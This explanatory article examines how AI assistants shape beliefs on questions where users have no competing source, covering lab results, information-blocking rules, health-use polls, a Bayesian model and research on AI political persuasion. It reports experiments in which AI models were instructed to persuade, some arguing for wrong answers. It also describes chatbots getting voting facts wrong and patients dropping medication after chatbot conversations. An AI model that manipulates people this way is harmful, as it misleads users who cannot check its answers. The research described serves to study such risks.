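# AI influence on beliefs where users have no competing source

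## When an AI assistant is the only source a person has

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in ordinary language. An assistant influences a person's beliefs when its answer leaves them believing something new, or believing something more firmly than before. The belief usually also depends on what the person already thought, what a friend, doctor or website says, and what happens afterwards. On some questions, the person has little or nothing to go on except the assistant's answer.

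Suppose that at six on a Friday evening, a patient gets a phone alert that her routine blood test results are on her clinic's online portal. Two values are flagged. Carbon dioxide is slightly above the reference range, which usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people, and the anion gap is slightly below it. The lab calculates the anion gap by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium. The "carbon dioxide" on a blood panel is mostly bicarbonate, so a rise in carbon dioxide lowers the anion gap if the other values stay the same. The patient has never heard of an anion gap, and her doctor won't comment until Tuesday. She pastes the results into an AI assistant and asks whether she should worry.

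KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* describes a similar case, that of Judith Miller, a 76-year-old in Milwaukee. Miller had the same two odd values. She wrote to her doctor about them and, while she waited, asked Claude, which reported nothing alarming. Four weeks and a couple of follow-up messages later, the doctor ordered a repeat test, which came back normal. Her case differs slightly from the invented one because she already had a sort of second opinion. The doctor had written that the tests were fine overall, but did not address the two values she was asking about.

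A question is uncontested, in the sense that matters for the assistant's influence, when three conditions hold together:

1. The person has a weak prior belief. Before the answer arrives she has no view, or holds one loosely, because she has little to base it on.
2. No competing source is within her reach, meaning another adviser, text or experience that could contradict the assistant.
3. There is no early feedback. Nothing will soon show her whether the answer was right.

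The definition describes a person at a particular time rather than a topic. A nurse who reads the same panel on the same Friday has a firm view of it. For the patient, the question stays uncontested until Tuesday. For Miller, it stayed uncontested for about a month, at least on the two values.

### How the conditions come apart

Any one of the three conditions (a weak prior belief, no competing source and slow feedback) can hold without the other two. Someone new to spreadsheets who asks for a formula has a weak prior belief, but can easily find help pages and test the formula right away. A programmer who maintains an old system that nobody else at her firm understands, and whose manual is lost, has no competing source. However, she has a firm idea of what is causing the fault and can test it in seconds by running the program. A voter with settled opinions who asks whether a higher minimum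 wage will reduce employment may wait years for feedback, if it ever comes, but economists and newspapers on both sides can contradict whatever the assistant tells him.

*AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), an OpenAI document on how Americans use ChatGPT for health, describes a case that shows how much it can matter whether a person can check an AI's claim. Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, told ChatGPT that her mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision, which the family had put down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis, which is dangerously high blood pressure, and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure straight away, the reading supported the warning, and she sought admission to a hospital. A normal reading would have counted against the warning just as quickly. OpenAI chose this story, so it doesn't show how often such exchanges go well. But it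 does show that a simple measurement can give a person a source other than the AI within minutes. No home device can do this for a question about an anion gap, which is calculated from a laboratory blood test.

### Two kinds of gap

"Nobody else to ask" can mean that the user knows nothing about a well-studied subject, or that hardly anyone has studied the subject. People often confuse the two, perhaps because they feel the same to the user. They need separate treatment because either can occur without the other.

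| | Rich literature | Thin literature |
|---|---|---|
| User knows little | A patient asks what her first cholesterol value means | A shopper asks whether an obscure herbal supplement is safe with her blood-pressure pills |
| User knows a good deal | A pharmacist asks about the usual dose of a common statin | A patient who has lived for years with a rare clotting disease asks about an uncommon treatment |

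If an assistant gets the cholesterol value wrong, anyone who checks could catch the error, because thousands of pages record the standard. But someone who checks an answer about the supplement may find little more than a seller's page. Researchers call such a topic a data void, and how assistants handle data voids is a separate problem.

Rich Kaplan of Seattle is a real example of the bottom right cell. He has a rare autoimmune clotting disease, and his insurer had refused to pay for a therapy that his clinician recommended. According to OpenAI, he had ChatGPT find studies, trials and case reports and write a literature review with citations, which supported an appeal that he won in arbitration. The literature was thin, but the question was clearly contested. Kaplan already had his clinician's recommendation, his insurer had good reason to dispute the review, and an arbitrator settled the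 matter.

A rich literature also makes it less clear that the second condition holds. If one search would find good pages on cholesterol, the Friday patient arguably has a competing source, provided she searches and can understand what she finds. Many people do search. In a poll by KFF (2026), a US health-policy nonprofit, 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information or advice in the past year. KFF adds that many search engines now put AI-generated summaries in their results, so the second source may be another AI system.

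### Why the result arrives before the doctor

Friday-evening test results are ordinary in the United States because of a federal rule. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", which roughly means practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. Before the regulations implementing this ban began to apply on April 5, 2021, many hospitals held sensitive results back until a clinician had seen them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) is in charge of the rule. Under ONC's *When would a delay in fulfilling a request for access* (2021), a policy of holding lab results "for any period of time" so that the clinician can review them first is likely to count as interference.

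ONC's *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results* (2021) explains that providers need not send results out unasked, though press accounts often describe the rule as a duty to publish every result at once. Providers must respond promptly once a patient requests access, and in practice the patient may see a result at the same time as the clinician. ONC has confirmed that patients can also agree with a provider to wait, for instance until the clinician has reviewed the result. Reed Smith's *The Rise and Withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception*, a law firm's analysis, describes a Texas law, in force since September 2025, that delays electronic release for 72 hours when a pathology or radiology report is reasonably likely to show a malignancy, or when a test may reveal a genetic marker. Kentucky has a similar law. The Texas delay would not apply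 to a routine panel with two mildly odd values.

The latest round of deregulation left the information-blocking rule in place. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported in October that the government had put off its proposals on information blocking. The final text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), amends Parts 170 and 172 of the health regulations, while the information-blocking rule is in Part 171.

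Immediate release of test results quickly led to a large increase in how often patients saw a result before their clinicians did. In *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients*, Steitz, Sulieman and colleagues (2021) studied results that Vanderbilt University Medical Center used to hold for one to fourteen days. Patients saw 10.4% of these results before their clinicians did when the delays were in place, and 40.3% after the center dropped them in January 2021. Vanderbilt is only one hospital system, but national survey data are consistent with this finding. In *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026) used a 2024 government survey and found that 58% of people with a recent test had seen results in their portal before hearing from their provider. Only 28% recalled being offered a choice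 about it.

Of those who looked first, 66% said they understood the results, and what they meant for their care, well or very well. The figure was 53% among people with low digital literacy and 77% among those with high digital literacy. *Patient Viewing and Comprehension of Immediately Released Test Results* (Lindenfeld et al., 2026), which drew on the same survey, reports that 26.8% understood "fairly well" and 6.6% poorly. So about a third of the people who see a result before their doctor explains it report an incomplete grasp of it, and some of the other two-thirds will have overestimated their understanding.

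*Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, a survey of 8,139 people at four academic medical centers, found that 96% preferred to get results immediately, even if nobody had reviewed them. Some medical groups object to immediate release. TechTarget's *Do information blocking, test result rules hurt patients?* reports that members of AMGA, a trade association, describe patients receiving grave news in an airport queue, or on a Friday evening with no doctor available until Monday. AMGA's Darryl Drevna told the outlet that such patients turn to Google. They increasingly turn to AI assistants as well.

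### How many people ask

The best figures come from KFF's poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. It found that 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year, and that 19% of all adults had used one to explain a medical test, a lab result or a diagnosis. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a separate sample of 3,488 adults in June 2026, reported almost the same numbers, 34% for health in general and 20% for lab results.

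One item in the KFF poll resembles the Friday case. Among people who had used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. That is about 9% of all adults, though the estimate is imprecise because only 458 respondents had used AI for health. In a second poll, published in June, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

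OpenAI's own counts are far larger and harder to interpret. In January 2026 it reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide concerned healthcare and that over 40 million people a day asked about it. *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, the company's product announcement that month, put the weekly number above 230 million. By August OpenAI was citing more than 300 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. These totals come from the company's analysis of its traffic and cover every sort of health question, including many from people who can easily see a doctor.

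OpenAI also reports that seven in ten US health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that users have nobody else to ask. Clinic hours cover only nine hours of the day, so 62% of conversations would fall outside them even if people asked questions evenly around the clock. People sleep for much of the remaining time, which makes the 70% figure stronger evidence, but they may simply use ChatGPT more in the evening for all purposes. The company's survey figure calls for even more caution, because it puts the share of US adults who used AI for health within three months at three in five, about twice what KFF found for a whole year.

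### Stated trust and the doctor's later word

Most people say they do not much trust AI assistants on health, which counts against the picture of a patient who relies on one alone. JUCM's *What Do You Tell Patients About Chatbots And Test Results?* cites an earlier KFF poll in which 29% of the public trusted chatbots for reliable health information, compared with about half for cooking or technology. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, a survey from October 2025, found that even among people who got health information from chatbots, only 18% rated it highly accurate. The figure for information from health care providers was 65%.

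Reported trust in AI health information depends heavily on who is asked and how. KFF found in 2026 that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, against 18% of those who had not. Across both groups, that is roughly a third of all adults, close to the older figure. Much of the public's distrust therefore comes from people who have not used AI for this purpose. Yet a Gallup poll reported by PBS found that only about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information "strongly" or "somewhat". Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between the two polls' results for users, and neither poll can establish whether trust leads to use or the reverse.

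In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a provider. These users had a competing source after the AI's answer, and a late correction is still very useful. The other 42% amount to about 12% of all adults. Among adults under 30, 21% asked and did not follow up. Some of them had no easy alternative, as 38% of AI health users under 30 said that not having a regular provider or an appointment was a major reason for asking.

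What the assistant tells a patient can also affect whether they make a follow-up visit. KFF found that 16% of adults had used AI to help them decide whether to seek medical care. A reassuring answer can therefore keep a patient from seeing the clinician who would have corrected it. The polls cannot show how often that happens.

People sometimes follow a chatbot even when they have a competing source, such as a doctor. Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida, told The Wall Street Journal that patients had used chatbot conversations to justify stopping lifesaving cholesterol medication, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This is one physician's account.

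### Outside medicine

The three conditions can also all hold where no lab is involved. For example, a voter may find a county bond measure she has never heard of near the bottom of a long ballot. The local paper may not have covered it, and the measure's effect on her taxes will take years to show. If the county prints an official voter guide, the second condition would not hold.

An unfamiliar legal form is similar. A tenant who has to answer a court notice can ask the clerk, but clerks in many US courts may not give legal advice, and the tenant may first learn of a mistake when the court rejects the filing after the deadline has passed. Health insurance paperwork falls between the medical and legal cases, and OpenAI counts 1.6 to 1.9 million ChatGPT messages a week about insurance, including claims and billing. Feedback on niche products varies in speed. Someone buying a replacement part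 for a discontinued pump may have only two reviews and the seller's page to go on. The buyer learns within a day whether the part fits, but perhaps only after two winters whether it lasts.

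## How much one message moves people who know little about the question

People who know little about a subject tend to change their minds more after a single message than people who know a lot. Bayesian statistics treats a belief as a degree of confidence that a person revises as evidence comes in. It gives a precise explanation for this difference and also predicts what happens when a second source contradicts the first. The evidence comes mostly from research on election campaigns and recent experiments on persuasion by AI models, and hardly any of it concerns lab results or niche products.

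### The Bayesian account

Suppose a voter is judging how good a county bond measure would be for her town, from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good). Her prior belief has a mean, which is her best guess, and a standard deviation (SD), which measures how unsure she is of that guess. A message about the bond also has a value and an SD. The message's SD is how far she expects a message from that source to miss the truth. Precision is 1/SD², so it rises as doubt falls. If both the prior and the message follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), then:

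new belief = (prior precision × prior mean + message precision × message) / total precision

The voter's new belief is an average of the old belief and the message, each weighted by its precision, or how much the voter trusts it. The precision of the new belief is the sum of those two precisions.

Suppose her best guess is 50, and she reads a message that puts the bond at 80, with an SD of 15. The message's precision is 1/225, or about 0.0044. If her prior is firm, with an SD of 5, its precision is 1/25, or 0.04, so the message gets a tenth of the total weight and she moves a tenth of the way, to 53. If her prior is weak, with an SD of 30, its precision is only about 0.0011, so the same message gets four-fifths of the weight and she moves to 74.

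A second source, independent of the first and one she considers equally reliable, then puts the bond at 40. Applying the formula again brings her estimate back to about 59 in the weak case and barely changes it in the firm case.

| | Before | After one message (80) | After a second source (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm prior (SD 5) | 50 | 53 | 52 |
| Weak prior (SD 30) | 50 | 74 | 59 |

A competing source makes a difference of about 15 points for the person with a weak prior and about one point for the person with a firm one. The single message also makes the person with the weak prior much more certain. The standard deviation of her belief falls from 30 to about 13, although she has heard from only one source.

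The result depends on how reliable she thinks the source is. If she gave the first message a standard deviation of 30 instead of 15, her estimate would be 65. The second source also has to be independent. A website that copied its figures from the same page as the first message adds little, though a reader who doesn't know this may count it in full.

The formula is useful because it makes two predictions that researchers can check, even though nobody thinks voters do this arithmetic. One message should move people with weak priors more than people with strong ones, and a contradicting source should undo much of that movement.

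### Why campaigns so rarely persuade

In a field experiment on campaigning, researchers randomly choose which voters receive a mailing, a phone call or a visit, and later compare their choices. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 such experiments and added nine of their own, run with a national door-to-door canvassing organization. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on candidate choice in general elections was zero.

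Kalla and Broockman explain these results by arguing that by election day voters have already taken in most of the information they care to keep, and can infer most of what they want to know about a candidate from the party label. In Bayesian terms, these voters have firm priors. Advertising from the other side probably did not cancel out the effect, because the experiments randomized individual voters and an opposing campaign could not have aimed its replies only at the people in the treatment group.

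Results from primaries and ballot measures support this reading. The same meta-analysis found that campaign contact does persuade voters in those contests, where no party label separates the options. It also found effects in general elections when campaigns contacted voters many months ahead, when measured soon after contact, but these effects faded before election day. When campaigns used the same tactics late, they usually had no effect, even immediately.

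Some people can also be persuadable even when the average effect is zero. In a summary of their work, Kalla and Broockman report that early experiments let the canvassing organization find groups of voters who stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, using those experiments to choose whom to visit gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than using polls and intuition.

Party loyalty, rather than knowledge, could explain the same pattern if voters in general elections refuse to abandon their party whatever they learn. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested the two explanations in four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential race, showing 291 messages to 113,742 people. Donald Trump had been president for almost four years, so most voters knew more about him than about Joe Biden. The experiments found that people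 were more easily persuaded by information about the candidate they knew less about. More informative messages also worked better, and some messages led people to desert their own party's candidate.

This is the best evidence from campaigns for the first prediction, since it compares better-known and less-known candidates within one election, where partisanship was intense throughout. It isn't a clean test, because Trump and Biden differed in many ways besides familiarity, which the experimenters could not assign at random.

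### What a contradicting message does

Experiments on framing support the second prediction. Framing means presenting an issue so that one consideration stands out. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman asked people about a plan to limit urban growth and about whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some participants read a frame from only one side, while others read frames from both. In the rally case, one frame stressed free speech and another stressed public safety.

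A strong frame shifted opinion on its own, but when people also saw a strong opposing frame, the two largely offset each other. Repeating a weak frame did not make up for its weakness. Kalla and Broockman rely on this work to argue that campaigns have little room to persuade in general elections, where everyone hears both sides.

The formula predicts roughly this result for two opposing messages of equal credibility. But Chong and Druckman gave their participants the text to read. A contradicting source helps a patient or a voter only if she comes across it, and she doesn't come across one on an uncontested question.

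### What changes when the user asks for the message

The voters who follow politics least are often not the ones campaigns move most, even though weak priors might be expected to make them the easiest to persuade. John Zaller explained why in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a message can change a person's opinion only if the person receives it, which means encountering and understanding it, and then accepts it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at noticing when one conflicts with their values, so they accept fewer of those that do. People who pay no attention to politics would accept almost any message they received, but they receive very few.

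As an invented example, suppose the least aware voters receive a message 10% of the time and accept it 80% of the time when they do. For moderately aware voters both figures are 50%, and for the most aware they are 90% and 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of each group who change their minds, which is highest among the moderately aware, at 25%, compared with 8% of the least aware and 9% of the most aware.

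A person who asks an AI assistant a question is almost certain to receive the message. If reception rises to 100% for everyone and acceptance stays the same, the figures become 80%, 50% and 10%. The least aware are now the easiest to persuade, because they no longer miss the message through inattention.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some people were using AI to research their ballots and even to decide whom to vote for. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

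Acceptance may also change when the user asks for the information. She chose the topic and wants an answer, so she has less reason to resist than someone approached by a canvasser at home. But people who ask are a self-selected group, and some ask because they already doubt something they have heard. Zaller wrote about news and campaigns, and his model doesn't establish which tendency is stronger.

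Researchers pay everyone in a survey experiment to read the message, so in that respect participants resemble people who ask an assistant a question and read its answer. This is one reason survey experiments usually find larger effects than field experiments do. Their results are misleading for ordinary advertising, which people often ignore, but they may be a better guide than field results to the effect of an assistant's answers.

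### AI models on a presidential race and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) offers the most useful comparison of a familiar and a less familiar question. In the weeks leading up to the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris (0) and Donald Trump (100) before and after a short conversation with an AI model that argued for one of them. Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Trump model were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris model.

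A second experiment asked 501 people about Massachusetts Question 4, a 2024 ballot measure to legalize and regulate some psychedelic substances. Among the 193 who did not start with an extreme view, those whose AI model argued for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more favorable to the measure than those whose model argued for a no vote. That is about eight times the gap found for the presidential race.

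The eightfold difference overstates the contrast because the presidential figure includes people who had settled on a candidate long before, while the ballot figure leaves out everyone with an extreme view. Lin and colleagues compared the people with extreme views with control groups in a separate analysis. Conversations moved the 99 strong opponents 14.8 points toward the measure and the 209 strong supporters 5.6 points away from it.

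Even the strong opponents moved a long way, probably because an extreme opinion can still be weakly held. Someone may rate legal psychedelics at 5 out of 100 because drugs sound dangerous, without having heard an argument about them. In the formula, this person has a low mean and a large SD. They can move further than someone who starts in the middle because the movement is a fixed share of the distance between the belief and the message.

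The same experiment tested whether the change spread to related questions. Among people without extreme views, the gap between the yes and no conversations was 16 points for psychedelic legalization in general and 9 points for drug legalization. For cannabis it was under 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Massachusetts voters had legalized cannabis in 2016 and had years of experience with it, so their existing views on it were probably firm. But the effect might be small simply because the models weren't arguing about cannabis.

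In experiments during the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues found gaps of about 10 points between people whose models argued for opposing candidates, even though both were prominent contests with party labels. In the published exchange with the journal's reviewers, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the research team suggested that new facts had less effect on Americans because they had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. This fits the Canadian case fairly well, because one of the candidates, Mark Carney, had entered electoral politics only months before. But American politics is also unusually polarized, and the experiments cannot separate the effects of polarization from those of prior knowledge.

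Less informed people also appear to move more within each country. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable. The researchers' reply to reviewers in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports that politically involved people consistently moved less, though still by a detectable amount. Involvement and knowledge usually go together but are not the same. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after seeing the data.

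AI can also persuade people on familiar topics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people on the minimum wage and on in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first, conversations with AI models raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points over a placebo, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, which Americans have debated for decades, the models shifted opinion by almost 14 points, compared with an estimate of about 6 for a real campaign ad.

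Joshua Kalla worked on both this study and the one that found zero effects in general elections. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues measured opinions about policies immediately after the conversation, whereas the field experiments measured votes for candidates at the end of a long campaign. Still, an AI model can clearly change someone's mind even when their prior is not weak, and a weak prior at most makes the change larger.

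### A quiz without a search engine

A quiz can show whether people end up believing something false, which the ballot measure experiments cannot do because opinions about ballot measures have no correct answer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave Americans ten questions with two possible answers each. Some were trivia, some paired a real answer with an invented one, and some asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

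A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, which was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders could earn a £10 bonus, twice their basic pay, and the most accurate quiz takers could earn the same. Quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful.

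During the quiz, these people faced nearly uncontested questions. The rules barred them from searching the web or using other AI tools, and the researchers revealed the answers only afterwards. But their priors were not always weak. Those who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Quiz takers' answers matched Claude's position 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders' position 59.9% of the time. Since the answer each persuader argued for was chosen at random, someone who ignored every message would have agreed with the persuader about half the time. Claude therefore raised agreement by around 17 points and the humans by around 10.

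When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose from about 70% to 82.4%. When it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell to 55.1%. People who talked to Claude had an average confidence of 79% in their answers, compared with 66.5% for those who worked alone, even though half of the advice was meant to mislead them. The Bayesian account predicts this rise, because any message that a person takes to be informative reduces her doubt.

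Schoenegger and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 12 easiest questions, which more than 90% of solo quiz takers had got right. If weak priors make people more persuadable, Claude should have swayed people more on the remaining questions. But the gap in accuracy between people given honest advice and people given misleading advice barely changed, falling from 27 points to 26. This is a crude test, since the remaining questions still varied in difficulty, but it should lower confidence that the first prediction holds everywhere.

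Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and the human persuaders were ordinary survey participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested newer models against people with proven skill, including elite debaters, and the AI was again more persuasive.

### Why these results don't transfer directly

Voters can still have other sources on ballot measures, even though the measures lack party labels. Massachusetts sends voters a booklet with arguments for and against each ballot question, and the news media covered the psychedelics measure. People in that experiment could have found a competing source by the next morning, but the researchers measured their opinions as soon as the conversation ended, before they had time to look for one.

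In nearly every experiment of this kind, participants have no competing source in the minutes between the message and the final rating, even if they will hear opposing views later. These experiments therefore measure unopposed influence, but only for its first few minutes. They don't show how long the influence stays unopposed, which is how uncontested questions differ from others.

In the US presidential experiment, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. This decay is hard to interpret, because part of it presumably came from forgetting and part from everything else people heard about Trump and Harris in the meantime. If a question is uncontested, people hear nothing else about it, so the belief might last longer. It might also fade faster, if people soon forget what they learn about subjects they rarely think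 about. Sometimes decay hardly matters because people act on the answer right away, as when a patient decides not to call her doctor.

The researchers also instructed the AI models to persuade. An assistant explaining a blood test has no such instruction, so its effect on beliefs will probably be less one-sided, unless a company or a flaw in training pushes its answers in one direction. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how far ordinary answers push people toward a particular view, though they are more useful for estimating how far people can be pushed.

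However, participants in the experiments had a warning that ordinary users don't get. The voters in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). It is uncertain whether such a warning matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people about a campaign chatbot's persuasive purpose reduced its effect by 6.8 points. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conversations that weaken belief in conspiracy theories, found no detectable reduction. If the first result is more typical, experiments that announce their purpose underestimate how much the same messages would persuade users who weren't warned.

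### Studies that come closer to a direct test

A direct test would keep the AI's message the same and vary how much people know or whether they have a competing source. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes a less direct test, in which the researchers sorted debate topics by how strongly people felt about them. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, summarize the result as showing that messages tailored to the reader were persuasive where opinions were weak or moderate, but not where people had strong personal feelings. Strength of feeling is only a rough stand-in for knowledge, because people can feel strongly about things they know little about.

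*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* studied American voters' preferences among candidates for prime minister of Australia, a topic nobody in the sample knew. Participants put questions to a simulated voice assistant, and a single biased answer shifted their voting preferences by more than 40% on the researchers' measure. The experiment closely resembles the situation of a user who asks an AI about something on which they have no competing source. But it had no comparison group of Americans judging American politicians, so it can't show how much of the shift came from unfamiliarity.

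Several studies measure what people already know and check whether it predicts how far they move, with conflicting results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics, with or without an AI summary. Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who were less familiar with the topic, but with summaries that stressed harms, familiarity made no detectable difference to attitudes. The formula does not explain why the direction of a message should matter.

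In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked stocks, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their rankings. Those who rated their own expertise higher changed their rankings less, a result the researchers describe as exploratory. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's changed theirs more, as expected if each person closes a share of the gap.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which found that expertise in physics, logic or probability did not help people resist an AI's arguments in that field. People who scored one standard deviation higher on "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. The researchers suggest that resisting required working through fluent arguments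 packed with information, and that willingness to do this mattered more than knowledge of the subject.

This finding suggests that general knowledge of a field is a poor guide to how firm someone's prior is on a specific question. A nurse knows far more about blood tests than the Friday patient, but if she has never dealt with a low anion gap, she may be nearly as easy to persuade about it. The finding doesn't refute the Bayesian account, since an expert may hold her view on a particular problem loosely.

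The closest study on competing sources is by Yazan and colleagues, who invented a city, Harborview, and a flood-barrier project about which no participant could have a prior opinion. The 407 UK participants first read an expert assessment that recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, and decided whether to approve that budget. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget then rejected it, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

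On an unfamiliar question, an assistant can persuade users to reject the view of a competing source they have just read. It is less clear that people prefer AI to experts, which is what Yazan and colleagues suggest. Participants always heard from the assistant after the experts, who had no chance to reply. Everyone talked to some version of the assistant, so the study can't show how many people would have switched simply because the researchers asked them again. The decision also had no consequences for the participants. If people gave the two sources equal weight, the split would be roughly even, and 54% to 60% is not far from that.

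Researchers have also varied how credible the AI seems, which in the formula means changing the message's SD. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it was politically biased. A critic can thus weaken an assistant's influence by casting doubt on it, without offering a different answer, but uncontested questions usually lack such critics too.

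None of these AI experiments randomly varies both what people know and whether a second source contradicts the assistant. Based on the table of worked figures, a competing source should matter far more to people with weak priors than to people with strong ones (about 15 points compared with one), but this has not been tested for AI assistants. To test it, researchers could teach an unfamiliar subject to a random half of their participants, give a random half of each group a second adviser who disagrees with the assistant, and ask everyone for their view again a month later.

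## How people decide whether to trust an answer they cannot check

In Bayesian terms, how much weight people give a message depends on how reliable they think its source is. A patient who asks an AI assistant about her anion gap can't judge the assistant's reliability by checking the answer, because she has nothing to compare it with. She has to rely on other signs, such as her opinion of AI in general, how the answer is written, and whether the assistant has been right before. Most research on how people use such signs is about human sources, and much of it predates the internet.

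### One article under two names

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. Five days earlier, the students had filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which asked for their views on four topics and how far they trusted many different sources. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some copies named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as the source, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, and others named the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

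The main analysis covered 61 students who attended all three sessions and read four articles each. The share of cases in which opinion moved toward the article's position exceeded the share in which it moved away by 23.0 percentage points for trusted sources and 6.6 for distrusted ones. The source's name affected how far students accepted what they read, but apparently not how much they learned, since they scored 84% for trusted sources and 82% for distrusted ones on a quiz about the articles.

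Four weeks later the difference had almost disappeared. Net change had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to 14% for distrusted ones, a delayed rise that psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers gradually stop connecting the content with its source, and so forget why they rejected it. If the same happens with AI, someone who discounts an answer because it came "only from a chatbot" may believe it a month later. However, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found in 1988 that the rise appears reliably when people learn the source after reading the message, whereas AI users know it beforehand.

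The credibility gap also varied widely by topic. It was 36 points for the submarine article, while for an article on the future of movie theaters the distrusted source did slightly better. Students could draw on their own moviegoing, but hardly any could judge a submarine reactor. This fits the idea that sources matter most where readers know least, though four topics and 61 students are too few to establish it. The experiment also had no version without a named source, so it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name helped or Pravda's hurt.

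### When people rely on the source instead of the argument

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to explain when the source of an argument matters most. In their model, people who are willing and able to think through an argument respond mainly to its quality, while people who lack the motivation or knowledge to do so rely more on cues such as the source's apparent expertise.

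In an experiment published in 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague had students consider a proposal to make seniors pass a comprehensive exam. Some students heard that it might start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, after they had left. The quality of the arguments made more difference to students who might have to take the exam, while the others paid more attention to whether the proposal came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a high school class.

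This experiment varied motivation, but the Friday patient is already highly motivated. The model predicts that she will fall back on cues because she lacks the knowledge to assess an argument about bicarbonate.

Knowing that an answer came from an AI assistant helps people little in judging it, because right and wrong answers come from the same source. People also disagree about what kind of source it is. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that someone who imagines an AI drawing on all available knowledge may defer to it, while someone who thinks it politically biased may resist before reading any argument. In transcripts of a chatbot that disputed conspiracy theories, they found people dismissing it as gullible, including one user who told it that it took anything written down as the truth.

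### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use, which were the experts' arguments, their credentials, their interests and biases, their track records, and whether other experts agree with them. He assumed that the experts were people and that the novice had at least two to compare. Magnus (2025) examines a similar list for AI in *On trusting chatbots* and concludes that most of the usual methods work badly.

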